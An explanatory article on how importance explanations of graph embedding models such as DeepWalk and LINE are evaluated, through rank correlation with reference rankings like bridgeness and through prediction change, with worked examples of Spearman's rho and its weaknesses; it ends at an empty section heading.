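# Evaluating explanations of embedding models by rank correlation with reference scores and by downstream prediction change

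## Embedding models and explanations of what shaped them

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents an item such as a word, a product or a member of a social network. The word also refers to the whole table of such vectors, with one row per item. An embedding model builds the table so that similar items lie close together, and other programs then use the vectors instead of the raw data. People can learn very little from reading these numbers, so an importance explanation gives each item or input feature a score that estimates how much it shaped the vectors. Sorting the scores gives a ranking. Researchers have evaluated such rankings by comparing them with a reference ranking they have reason to trust, and by altering the top-ranked elements and measuring how much predictions made from the embedding change.

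Much of this research concerns graphs, in which nodes stand for people, papers or words and edges for the links between them. Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, introduced one of the best-known ways to embed a graph's nodes. They tested it on networks including BlogCatalog, which has 10,312 bloggers and 333,983 links. DeepWalk used only the links to turn each blogger into a vector of 128 numbers. The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict each blogger's topics of interest from the vectors. A model like this, which learns to predict labels from existing embeddings, is called a downstream classifier. With labels for only 10% of the bloggers, it reached a micro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy pooled over all labels) of 36.0%, compared with 31.1% for the best older method, though the older method was slightly ahead with labels for 90%. Because DeepWalk learns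 the vectors without using the labels, the same vectors can be used for any number of classifiers.

### How DeepWalk learns its vectors

DeepWalk adapts skip-gram to graphs. Skip-gram is a language-modelling technique that adjusts each word's vector until it predicts the words around it. DeepWalk treats nodes as words and random walks as sentences. Each walk starts at a node and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, stopping after a fixed number of steps. On BlogCatalog, Perozzi and his co-authors started 80 walks from every node.

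Skip-gram training begins with random vectors. For each node v on a walk, the algorithm takes the nodes within a window of w steps on either side (w was 10 on BlogCatalog) and nudges the vector of v, written Φ(v), to reduce

−log Pr(nodes in the window | Φ(v)).

Suppose a walk visits Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev in that order. With a window of one step, training adjusts Ben's vector to predict Ana and Cleo, and Cleo's to predict Ben and Dev. A window of two adds Dev to Ben's targets. The order of nodes within the window doesn't matter. When nodes often appear on the same walks, their vectors are trained to predict mostly the same nodes and so move closer together. A tightly knit group of bloggers therefore forms a cluster of nearby points.

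Computing that probability exactly would require comparing every node with every other node. To avoid this, DeepWalk places the nodes at the leaves of a binary tree and predicts the path to the correct leaf. For BlogCatalog, this takes about 14 yes-or-no decisions instead of a choice among 10,312 nodes.

### Models that need retraining and models that can be rerun

The vectors in DeepWalk are free parameters, linked to the graph only through training. Deleting an edge doesn't change them until the model is retrained on new walks. LINE, another widely used model, also learns its vectors as free parameters. According to *Improving Skip-Gram based Graph Embeddings via Centrality-Weighted Sampling* (2019), LINE learns from pairs of direct neighbours instead of random walks, and it trains two sets of vectors separately before joining them. One set makes linked nodes similar, and the other gives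 each node one vector as a predictor and another as the thing predicted.

When a graph changes, DeepWalk needs more training but doesn't have to start from scratch. Perozzi and colleagues point out that it can be trained on new walks from the changed region only, which saves time.

Computing time matters a great deal for explanations, because the obvious way to find out how much a node shaped an embedding is to change the node's edges, learn the embedding again and compare the results. Park and Neville (2023), in *Generating Post-hoc Explanations for Skip-gram-based Node Embeddings*, timed a method that does this for each node in turn. With DeepWalk, it took 214 hours of single-process computing on a network of 4,777 words from Wikipedia.

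*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, an encoder that learns functions for computing a node's vector instead of storing a separate vector for each node. Each node starts with its own features, such as the words in a post or the node's number of edges. The encoder combines the vectors of a sample of the node's neighbours, for instance by taking their mean, appends the result to the node's current vector, and passes both through a layer of learned weights. A second round brings in information from nodes two steps away, and two rounds worked well in practice. All nodes share the same weights, so after training, anyone can delete an edge or supply an unseen graph and compute new vectors without changing the weights.

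Rerunning is faster and also gives a cleaner comparison, because two DeepWalk tables trained on the same graph can differ if training started from different random numbers.

### Why a vector is harder to explain than a label

A classifier gives an explanation method a definite output to explain. If a model predicts a high risk of death from prostate cancer, the method can divide the credit for that probability among the patient's age, test results and so on. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses this example to contrast classifiers with models that output only a representation. Such models have no predicted label to explain, and there is no obvious reason to explain one coordinate of the vector rather than another.

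They solve this by computing a single number, the inner product (multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results) of an item's original vector and the vector the model produces when the input varies. Standard feature-importance methods can then divide this number among the input features as they would a class probability. The method works for any model that maps an input to a vector, but the researchers choose which number to compute, and a different choice could rank the features differently.

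It is also unclear what should count as a change. For a classifier, a natural threshold is a flipped label. Kang, Han and Park (2024), in *UNR-Explainer*, note that an embedding has no such threshold, because removing almost any nearby edge moves a node's vector a little. If every movement counted, almost every nearby edge would explain the vector. They count a change only if it replaces some of the node's nearest neighbours in the embedding.

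Reading the coordinates one by one does not usually help. Perozzi and his co-authors call DeepWalk's representation distributed, meaning that several coordinates together express each social pattern and each coordinate contributes to several patterns. A more basic reason is that the half of LINE that pulls linked nodes together depends on the vectors only through their inner products, which do not change when all the vectors are rotated together. For example, two nodes at (2, 1) and (1, 3) have inner product 2 + 3 = 5. A quarter turn moves them to (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), and the inner product is still 3 + 2 = 5. The model fits the graph exactly as well as before, but the first node now has the larger second coordinate instead of the smaller. Hamilton and colleagues observe that the objectives of many such methods, including DeepWalk and LINE, are unchanged by rotation, and that the embedding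 space can therefore drift during retraining.

Some researchers think individual coordinates can be explained. Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, match each coordinate with graph statistics such as degree, the number of edges a node has. In a small karate-club network, degree stood out for both the instructor and the club president, mainly in coordinates 14 and 15 of 16. They add that the coordinates that stand out can vary. Their score for a node multiplies the value of a coordinate by the value of a statistic, so it is high whenever both are high. A high score therefore does not show that the model relied on the statistic. Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024), in *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, train embeddings so that each coordinate corresponds to a distinct structure in the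 graph. This helps with models built for the purpose but does not make ordinary DeepWalk embeddings easier to explain.

### Node importance and feature importance

Importance explanations explain an embedding in terms of its input rather than its coordinates. A node-importance explanation scores nodes, while a feature-importance explanation scores properties of the items, such as the words in a document or the degree of a node. Either can be global, covering the whole embedding, or local, covering one item's vector.

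Park and Neville's GRAPH-wGD gives a global node-importance explanation of a finished embedding. For each node, it samples up to 100 neighbours and computes how strongly further training would pull on each neighbour's vector. It averages these pulls, giving extra weight to those whose direction suggests that the node links separate clusters. The nodes with the highest averages form the explanation. Because the method needs no retraining, scoring the Wikipedia network's DeepWalk embedding took 23 seconds.

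*TACENR* (Papanikou and Pitoura, 2026) produces local feature-importance explanations. Given one node, it collects the nodes whose vectors are most and least similar to that node's vector. It then fits a simple model, by default a linear regression, that predicts this similarity from the nodes' attributes, their structural statistics and their distance in the graph. The explanation consists of the features that contribute most to the prediction. For node2vec, a close relative of DeepWalk, closeness in the graph was highly important. Such scores require some care to interpret, because a regression picks up any feature that correlates with similarity. Node2vec never receives a node's degree as an input, so a high score for degree would describe a pattern in its vectors without showing how the pattern arose.

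Local and global scores also serve different purposes, because a node can strongly affect the vector of its one close neighbour while barely affecting the rest of the embedding table.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Researchers often conflate the two. Embedding models don't make decisions, so here faithfulness means how accurately an explanation identifies what the model depends on.

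An explanation can help users make better decisions even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the silly ones, and so make better decisions.

Park and Neville study a less artificial case, co-authorship at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Ranking authors by their number of co-authors puts G. Hinton, Y. Bengio and M. Jordan at the top, while GRAPH-wGD puts R. Rosales and I. Guyon there. The two lists of eight share no names. Park and Neville suggest that the lists differ because an author whose many collaborators are all close together in the embedding may have little effect on the rest of it. Fame doesn't show which list is more faithful,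 though most people in the field would probably find the famous names more convincing.

Researchers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting the model directly. They can read every number in a DeepWalk embedding table, but the table does not record which nodes' edges shaped those numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot help, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. For similar reasons, they argue, nobody can supply correct explanations to compare against. Researchers must therefore rely on proxies, which test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their conclusions can vary. Jacovi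 and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

### Two indirect tests

Rank correlation compares the explanation with a reference ranking that the researcher treats as correct. Park and Neville base theirs on bridgeness, a score for how strongly a node connects different clusters. They give a mathematical argument linking bridgeness to a node's influence on the embedding. Spearman's rho measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Because a computer derives the reference from the graph and the embedding, human taste does not affect the evaluation in the way Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. However, if bridgeness is a poor guide to what shaped a particular embedding, a faithful explanation will score badly.

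Prediction change tests an explanation by altering the graph and needs no reference ranking. The researcher trains a downstream classifier on the embedding and records its predicted probabilities, then rewires the edges of the nodes that the explanation ranks highest. After retraining or rerunning the embedding model, the researcher measures how much the probabilities have changed. If the explanation is faithful, they should change more than when less important nodes are rewired. Similarly, researchers in language processing erase supposedly important words and check whether the model's decision changes. For embeddings, the test relies on a classifier trained with labels that the embedding model never had, so it detects only changes in the vectors that affect the classifier's predictions.

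Park and Neville applied both tests to the same explanations. They used six methods to score nodes for DeepWalk and LINE embeddings of the Wikipedia and BlogCatalog networks, and reported a rank correlation and a prediction change for each.

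## Where the reference ranking comes from

The meaning of a rank correlation depends on where the reference ranking came from. Park and Neville use bridgeness, a score that a proof links to importance. Other researchers change each element individually and measure the effect, plant a known structure in artificial data, use the coefficients of a simple model, or use the ranking from another explanation method. None of these rankings is the true explanation. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces a method for explaining graph neural networks, compares collecting the true explanation to asking a trained model what it was thinking.

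A correlation of 0.8 would therefore support different conclusions in different studies. If the reference is bridgeness, the correlation shows that the explanation agrees with a stand-in for importance, and the proof is still needed to link the two. If the reference is measured effects, the correlation supports a claim about one kind of change to the input. With planted structure, it shows how well the explanation recovers what the researcher put into the data, which may not be what the model uses. With coefficients, it shows how well the method works on a model simple enough to understand without it. With scores from another explanation method, it shows only that the two methods agree.

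### How bridgeness relates to importance

Bridgeness starts from a division of the graph into clusters. For a node v in cluster C,

Bridgeness(v) = γ(C) × (number of edges from v to other clusters).

The factor γ(C) can give some clusters more weight than others, but Park and Neville set it to 1, so bridgeness is a simple count. Suppose two of Ana's seven edges lead to other clusters, and three of Ben's four edges do. Ana's bridgeness is 2 and Ben's is 3, so Ben ranks higher despite having fewer edges.

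Park and Neville illustrate the idea with a graph of three clusters. Rewiring the node with the most edges moves many vectors in its own cluster, but the other two clusters keep their positions relative to each other. Rewiring the node with the highest bridgeness shifts all three clusters relative to one another.

To prove anything about this, they need a definition of importance. They rewire v, learn the embedding again and compare the total distance between vectors before and after. If node i has degree d_i, old vector w_i and new vector w′_i, then

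Importance(v) = | Σ ‖w_i/√d_i − w_j/√d_j‖² − Σ ‖w′_i/√d_i − w′_j/√d_j‖² |,

where both sums run over all pairs of nodes i and j. Dividing by √d reduces the noise that comes from differences in degree. For example, take a node of degree 4 at (4, 0) and a node of degree 9 at (0, 3). Their scaled vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the squared distance between them is 5. If rewiring moves the first node's vector to (2, 0), its scaled vector becomes (1, 0) and the squared distance falls to 2, a change of 3. However, the formula adds up the distances before comparing them, so another pair whose squared distance rises from 2 to 5 would cancel this out. An embedding can change a good deal while this measure of importance stays at zero.

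The rewiring removes v's edges to other clusters. For each edge removed, it adds a self-loop (an edge from a node to itself) at each end, so every node keeps its degree.

### What the two theorems establish

Theorem 1 concerns spectral embeddings, whose coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of a degree-normalised matrix of the graph's edges. By this theorem, if rewiring removes all of a node's edges to other clusters, the node with the greatest importance also has the greatest bridgeness.

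The proof uses normalised association, which is the share of the total degree of a cluster's nodes that comes from edges inside the cluster. Replacing a node's outgoing edges with self-loops raises this share. Park and Neville equate a node's importance with twice the total rise over all clusters, and conclude that the node with the most outgoing edges must cause the largest rise.

This conclusion follows when all clusters have the same total degree, but not in general, because each share has the cluster's total degree in its denominator. Suppose a node has six edges to another cluster, and both clusters have a total degree of 200. Rewiring the node raises each of the two shares by 6/200, or 0.06 in total. Now suppose a node has half the bridgeness, with three edges from a cluster with a total degree of 20 to one with a total degree of 200. Rewiring this node raises the shares by 3/20 + 3/200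 = 0.165, nearly three times as much.

The proof also uses an identity from spectral clustering that holds when the sum of distances covers linked pairs of nodes, whereas the definition of importance covers all pairs. The sum over all pairs can change while the sum over linked pairs stays the same. For example, if three nodes in a chain have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their scaled vectors, the squared distances between linked nodes add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and those between all pairs to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. If the last node moves to 0, the linked total is still 2, but the total for all pairs drops to 2. The proof is therefore better evidence about distances between linked nodes than about importance as Park and Neville define it.

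Theorem 2 extends the result to DeepWalk, using earlier research showing that DeepWalk approximately factorises a matrix. That matrix describes a denser graph, whose weighted edges join any two nodes that a walk can connect within the window. The theorem concerns bridgeness in this denser graph, and its proof assumes the window is long enough for degrees in the denser graph to correspond to those in the original. Park and Neville then argue that the node with the highest bridgeness in the denser graph is likely to have the highest in the original graph too, but they write this step as an approximation. They expect similar results for LINE by analogy.

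Even if both theorems hold exactly as stated, they identify only the most important node, whereas Spearman's rho depends on the whole order. Suppose the true order of importance of five nodes is A, B, C, D, E, and their order by bridgeness is A, E, D, C, B. Both theorems are satisfied because A comes first in each order, but an explanation that gave the true order would have a correlation of 0 with bridgeness. On the Wikipedia network, Park and Neville computed their correlations over the 40% of nodes with the highest degrees, or about 1,900 nodes, and the theorems determine the position of only one of them.

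The theorems and the experiments also use different clusters. In the theorems, the clusters come from the graph, or from the denser graph that stands in for DeepWalk. In the experiments, Park and Neville ran spectral clustering on the learned embedding and set the number of clusters to the number of class labels, which was 40 for Wikipedia. Using the embedding makes sense because it is what the explanation is about. But a clustering algorithm can split a natural group or merge two separate ones, and these mistakes affect the reference scores. If a node's eight neighbours all belong to its own cluster, its bridgeness is 0. If the algorithm is set to find one more cluster and splits that group in half, the node's bridgeness could become 4 without any change to an edge or a vector.

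GRAPH-wGD also uses the learned vectors, so part of its agreement with bridgeness could come from this shared input. GENI, one of the methods Park and Neville compare it with, is even more closely connected to the reference because it is trained to predict bridgeness, using nodes with known bridgeness. GENI's correlation shows how well it learned bridgeness, whether or not bridgeness is a good guide to importance.

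### Measuring the effect of each element singly

In the theorems, bridgeness predicts what would happen if one node were rewired and the embedding learned again. Doing this for each node separately and ranking the nodes by the results would give a more direct reference. The ranking would be a complete order and would not depend on a theorem.

The slow node-by-node method that Park and Neville timed, called Greedy, is a version of this procedure. They test it as one of the explanation methods, and it scores each node by the total absolute change in a classifier's predicted probabilities. Its rankings had correlations of 0.010 to 0.160 with bridgeness on the Wikipedia and BlogCatalog networks. An explanation that matched Greedy perfectly would therefore have scored 1 if Greedy had been the reference, but close to zero against bridgeness.

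A researcher's choice between two reasonable references can therefore determine whether an explanation looks good or bad. This does not refute the theorems, which concern distances between vectors rather than predictions and do not cover the lower ranks.

Single-element measurements also miss effects that depend on several elements together. Suppose Ana and Ben both link the same two clusters. If a researcher rewires the edges of only one of them, the other's edges still hold the clusters together and the embedding may hardly change. Both therefore receive low scores, although rewiring them together would separate the clusters. The measurements also include random differences from retraining, which matter most for nodes with small effects.

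### Structure planted in synthetic data

Researchers who generate their own data can decide in advance which parts of it should matter. To test explanations of graph neural networks, they commonly attach small house-shaped patterns to a random graph and label nodes by their position in a house. A good explanation of a node's label should pick out the edges of its house. This kind of reference usually divides edges into relevant and irrelevant without ranking them within each group, so it suits measures of overlap better than rank correlation.

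Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, objected that a model trained on such data may not use the planted structure. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a set of tools for evaluating explanations, restate the problem with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D, so a model could rely on C and D and still be very accurate. A faithful explanation of that model would rank C and D first and score poorly. If the reference order is A, B, C, D and the explanation gives C, D, A, B, Spearman's rho is −0.6. An unfaithful explanation that gave the planted order would have a rho of 1.

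Faber and his co-authors experimented with three benchmarks called infection, community and saturation. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of graph neural networks, they tested five explanation methods on models with accuracies between 0.81 and 1.00. Their objection still applies when accuracy is high, since the model that relies on C and D could be highly accurate too.

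House-shaped patterns have the same weakness. A house consists of a triangle on top of a square, so a model might need to recognise only one of the two. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the full house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the smaller triangles and squares. It proposes searching for the pattern that best accounts for a particular trained network's predictions and using that as the reference. This reference is more relevant to the model, but it is measured from the model's behaviour rather than known in advance.

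Later researchers have mostly accepted the objection. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the planted explanation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that in some datasets even choosing a node or edge at random can recover the planted explanation. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method explains the model well.

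One way to check a planted reference is to test it as if it were an explanation. *GInX-Eval* (2023) evaluates the planted explanation alongside other methods, as well as an inverted version that gives each edge a weight of 1 minus its planted weight. If removing the planted edges harms a model no more than removing the other edges, there is little reason to think the model relied on the planted ones.

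Planted explanations can still be a reasonable guide to which explanation methods are better, at least on some datasets. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared scores based on planted explanations with scores based on the model's own predictions, which measure whether an explanation is necessary for a prediction and whether it is sufficient on its own. On three datasets, the two kinds of score had a strong positive correlation across explanation methods. This result does not show that the model used the planted structure in every case, and the correlation cannot be assumed for a new dataset.

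Agarwal and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts when generating the data. Their generator, SynthGauss, draws points from well-separated clusters and makes the features independent within each one. For every cluster, it randomly chooses which features affect the label and how strongly. Because the features in a cluster carry no information about each other, a model cannot use one in place of another. Agarwal and colleagues offer a proof that any accurate model trained on the data will follow the planted explanation. Doing the same for graphs would be hard because a node's properties constrain each other. For example, a node's degree limits how many edges it can have to other clusters.

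### Planting a relation directly in an embedding

In *Rethinking Node Representation Interpretation through Relation Coherence*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) found a way to build structure into an embedding without training a model. They used it to test methods that identify which relations between nodes an embedding captures, such as whether two nodes share an edge, how far apart they are in the graph or how similar their attributes are.

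For each relation, they fill a matrix S with the similarity of every pair of nodes. They then decompose it into eigenvectors U and eigenvalues Σ, so that S = UΣUᵀ, and use

Z = UΣ^(1/2)

as the embedding, keeping only the leading coordinates if they want a smaller one. The inner products between the rows of Z reproduce the similarities in S, exactly if they keep all the coordinates and approximately otherwise. The method under test scores every relation on the list, and the planted relation should come first.

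Lin and colleagues repeat this for each relation and report the mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 if it ranks the planted relation first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. If the planted relations came second, first and second in three tests, the average would be (1/2 + 1 + 1/2)/3, or about 0.67.

The paper tests three methods on six graphs. Its own method, NCI, checks whether nodes that are similar according to a relation are also close in the embedding, while tolerating small errors in the order. The second method uses Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, to compare similarities with distances. The third, property classification, treats the task as predicting a property from the vectors. The last row of the table gives the expected score for a random order, assuming seven relations for most graphs and five for Brazil and USA, which have no node attributes.

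| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | Brazil | USA | Photo | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Property classification | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Random order | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Property classification, an established approach, did little better than chance on Cora and no better than chance on Brazil. Nobody could have found this by looking at the method's output on ordinary embeddings. NCI's advantage over Kendall's tau is less clear. Lin and colleagues report that it reduced errors by 39% on average, but this includes a 100% reduction on Computers, where the error fell from 0.12 to zero. The average for the other five graphs is about 26%.

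No model is trained, so none can take a shortcut around the planted relation. However, Lin and colleagues prove that the embedding captures the relation perfectly only when it has as many coordinates as the graph has nodes. They used 512 coordinates for most graphs, including one with 13,752 nodes. With so few, another relation might fit the embedding almost as well, and a method could score lower because of a flaw in the reference. In a separate test on the USA graph, Kendall's tau became less accurate when the number of coordinates fell below half the number of nodes.

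The test also plants only one relation at a time, whereas an embedding from DeepWalk may reflect several. It concerns which relation an embedding captures, not which nodes shaped it. A similar test for node importance would need an embedding for which the researcher knew how much each node had contributed.

### The coefficients of a transparent model

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can read the coefficients, so they provide a reference without synthetic data. Agarwal and colleagues use them to evaluate explanations of individual predictions. One of their measures, which they call rank correlation, is Spearman's rho between an explanation's ranking of the features and the ranking given by the coefficients.

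The comparison used 1,000 cases from HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features. Rankings based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each feature changes, had a correlation of 1.000 with the model's coefficients. The correlation was 0.946 for LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, and 0.291 for SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. On the Adult Income dataset, the correlations were 1.000 for gradients, 0.876 for LIME and 0.319 for SHAP.

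Gradients were bound to get perfect scores. In a logistic regression, each feature's gradient is its coefficient multiplied by a number that is the same for all features, so gradients and coefficients rank the features identically. SHAP's scores also depend on the values of the features in each case. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that both approaches have a natural justification for linear models, with the coefficient as a global attribution and the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value as a local one. Suppose income has a coefficient of 2 and debt a coefficient of 1. For an applicant with an income value of 0.1 and a debt value of 0.9, income ranks first by coefficient, but debt ranks first by product (0.9 against 0.2), so the choice of reference determines which method scores higher.

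*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) objects to treating one set of coefficients as the truth for every case. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) argues that the *OpenXAI* benchmark favours gradients and LIME over SHAP, even though gradients and LIME give every applicant the same explanation when the model is a logistic regression. Such an explanation may describe the model well, but it can't show why two applicants received different decisions.

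Gradients also did best when Agarwal and colleagues perturbed the features that each method ranked highest on HELOC. The predicted probability changed by 0.076 for gradients, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for a random ranking. This agreement with the coefficients may not be independent evidence that gradients are better. If a perturbation shifts every feature by a similar amount, features with large coefficients will have the largest effects, and the test then measures importance in the same way as the coefficients.

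The choice of reference can also affect other evaluations. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) presents a different test of explanations and supports it partly by showing how well its results correlate with *OpenXAI* scores. If the coefficients are a biased reference, the judgement of the new test could be biased too.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues more broadly that existing references either are global, and so unsuitable for local explanations, or do not work across explanation techniques. It instead derives importance from the model's behaviour by estimating how much each feature contributes to the output. This avoids using one fixed ranking for all cases, but again raises the question of how to measure a contribution.

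A global reference is less of a problem for GRAPH-wGD, whose scores are also global. However, DeepWalk has no coefficients linking each node to the finished vectors. A researcher could test a method on a simpler embedding model whose workings are known, but would still need a reason to expect the result to hold for DeepWalk.

### Agreement with another method

Agarwal and colleagues took their rank-correlation measure from earlier research that compared pairs of explanations without assuming that either was correct. The calculation is the same when one of them is a reference. Such measures are symmetric, as *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* points out, so swapping the explanation and the reference leaves the score unchanged, and the score doesn't indicate which ranking is right.

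Two methods can also agree because they both pick up the same simple property. Baig and Akoglu (2015), in *Correlation of Node Importance Measures*, compared 15 ways of choosing which nodes to remove to break up a network. They included PageRank, which favours nodes that a random walker visits often, and betweenness, which favours nodes on many of the shortest paths between others. Despite their different definitions, the two measures fell into the same group of similar rankings in 67 of 68 real networks. An explanation that only reproduced PageRank would probably agree well with betweenness, whatever the embedding model had learned.

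Bridgeness overlaps with degree in a similar way, because a node cannot have more edges to other clusters than it has edges in total. Park and Neville include degree and PageRank when they test explanations by rewiring nodes, but not in their tables of rank correlations. It is therefore hard to know how much of an explanation's agreement with bridgeness comes from identifying bridges and how much from favouring well-connected nodes.

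## What Spearman correlation measures and what it misses

Spearman's rho, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, is the Pearson correlation of two sets of ranks. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. To compute rho for an explanation, a researcher ranks the nodes by their reference scores and then by the explanation's scores. If node i has rank R_i in the reference and S_i in the explanation, and m is the average rank, then

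ρ = Σ(R_i − m)(S_i − m) / √[Σ(R_i − m)² × Σ(S_i − m)²].

For n nodes without ties, each sum under the square root equals n(n² − 1)/12, and the formula reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a node's two ranks. The following example compares two explanations with a reference ranking of six nodes.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
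| Explanation X | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Explanation Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

In each explanation, two nodes are each one place off, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. But the top two nodes in X are A and C, while in the reference and in Y they are A and B. A researcher who rewired the top two nodes would therefore choose the right pair using Y but not using X.

Squaring the rank differences gives large errors disproportionate weight. An explanation that swapped A and F and kept the other ranks the same would have Σd² = 25 + 25 = 50 and a rho of −0.43.

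Rho doesn't change when scores are rescaled in a way that preserves their order, so a count of edges can be compared directly with GRAPH-wGD's averages of training pulls. For example, scores of 1, 10 and 100 give the same ranking as their logarithms, 0, 1 and 2. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measures how much explanations shift when the input changes slightly, uses rank correlations partly for this reason. Rho also uses every node's position in the ranking. Once the reference exists, testing another explanation requires only sorting, whereas prediction change requires new vectors for every set of nodes tested.

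### Tied ranks

Nodes with tied scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Ties are likely with bridgeness because it is a count. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, examined a similar count, the number of incoming links to each page of the English Wikipedia. Of about four million pages, 99.95% had as many incoming links as at least one other page.

Suppose that, among six test nodes, A has three edges to other clusters and the others have none. In the reference, A has rank 1 and the other five each have rank 4, the average of ranks 2 to 6. If an explanation ranks the nodes from A to F without ties, the full formula gives a rho of 0.655. The shortcut assumes there are no ties, so it incorrectly gives 0.714. Any explanation without ties that ranks A first gets 0.655, the highest rho possible without ties.

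Another approach is to break the ties in every possible way and average the resulting correlations. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that statisticians developed this approach for comparisons with a reference ranking. In the example, it gives only 0.429. Both approaches treat a tie as missing information about which node should come first. But two nodes with no edges to other clusters are equal in bridgeness, so the explanation has no order to recover. It therefore helps to report the highest possible score alongside rho.

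Breaking ties by node number can make an explanation look better than it is. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document ID inflated the similarity between search-engine rankings, because tied documents then appeared in the same order in both lists. They used a different similarity measure, but rho has the same problem if both the reference and the explanation contain ties.

### Errors at the top count no more than errors at the bottom

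The problem with X and Y becomes more serious in a large graph. Park and Neville tested about 1,900 nodes on the Wikipedia word network. With 1,900 nodes, an explanation that swaps the top ten with the next ten has none of the right nodes in its top ten, but rho is 0.999998. If it instead swaps the top ten with the nodes at places 951 to 960, in the middle of the ranking, rho is still 0.984.

Vigna found a real example using Kendall's tau, which has the same weakness. He compared two measures of how central a Wikipedia page is, closeness and harmonic centrality. Both depend on the distances from other pages, but closeness gives very high scores to pages that are almost isolated. The top 20 pages by harmonic centrality included the United States, France and World War II, while the top 20 by closeness included a remix album and several lists of members of parliament. Tau was still 0.92, because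 the two measures agreed almost exactly on 89% of the pages.

### Ranks discard the size of the scores

If three nodes have bridgeness 100, 10 and 9, swapping the first two in the ranking gives a rho of 0.5, and so does swapping the last two, even though the first pair differs by 90 edges and the second by one.

This matters most when many scores are close to zero, because tiny differences then determine much of the order. If an explanation of 100 nodes ranks the 20 important ones perfectly but puts the other 80, whose scores are nearly zero, in random order, its expected rho is only about 0.49. In Vigna's data, the tau between a page's number of incoming links and its PageRank was 0.75 for all pages but only 0.31 for pages with one or two incoming links.

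*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with two explanations of why a model classified a seven-word film review as positive. Both give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 in one case and 0.80 in the other. The other six words have scores between 0.01 and 0.06, and their order in one explanation is the reverse of their order in the other. Kendall's tau is −0.43 and Spearman's rho is −0.25, although most people would say that the explanations agree. Pearson's correlation of the raw scores is 0.99.

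For this reason, Jukić and his co-authors recommend Pearson's correlation for comparing explanations. They report that it was consistently higher than tau across their datasets and models. For one pair of methods applied to film reviews, Pearson's correlation was 0.60 and tau was 0.28. But a higher number is not necessarily more accurate, and the two measures have different scales. For data with a bivariate normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a tau of about 0.41, so noise among small scores can explain only part of the gap. Pearson's correlation can also depend almost entirely on one very large score, as in the example with "great". In a graph with one exceptional hub, two explanations could have a Pearson correlation near 1 while disagreeing about every other node.

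*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) handles small scores differently. It notes that scores can be practically identical without being exact ties, in which case average ranks don't help. So it keeps the order of the top k items and gives the other N − k the same rank, (N + k + 1)/2. With six nodes and k = 2, the last four would each have rank 4.5. This removes the noise among unimportant items but requires choosing k.

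### Positive and negative scores

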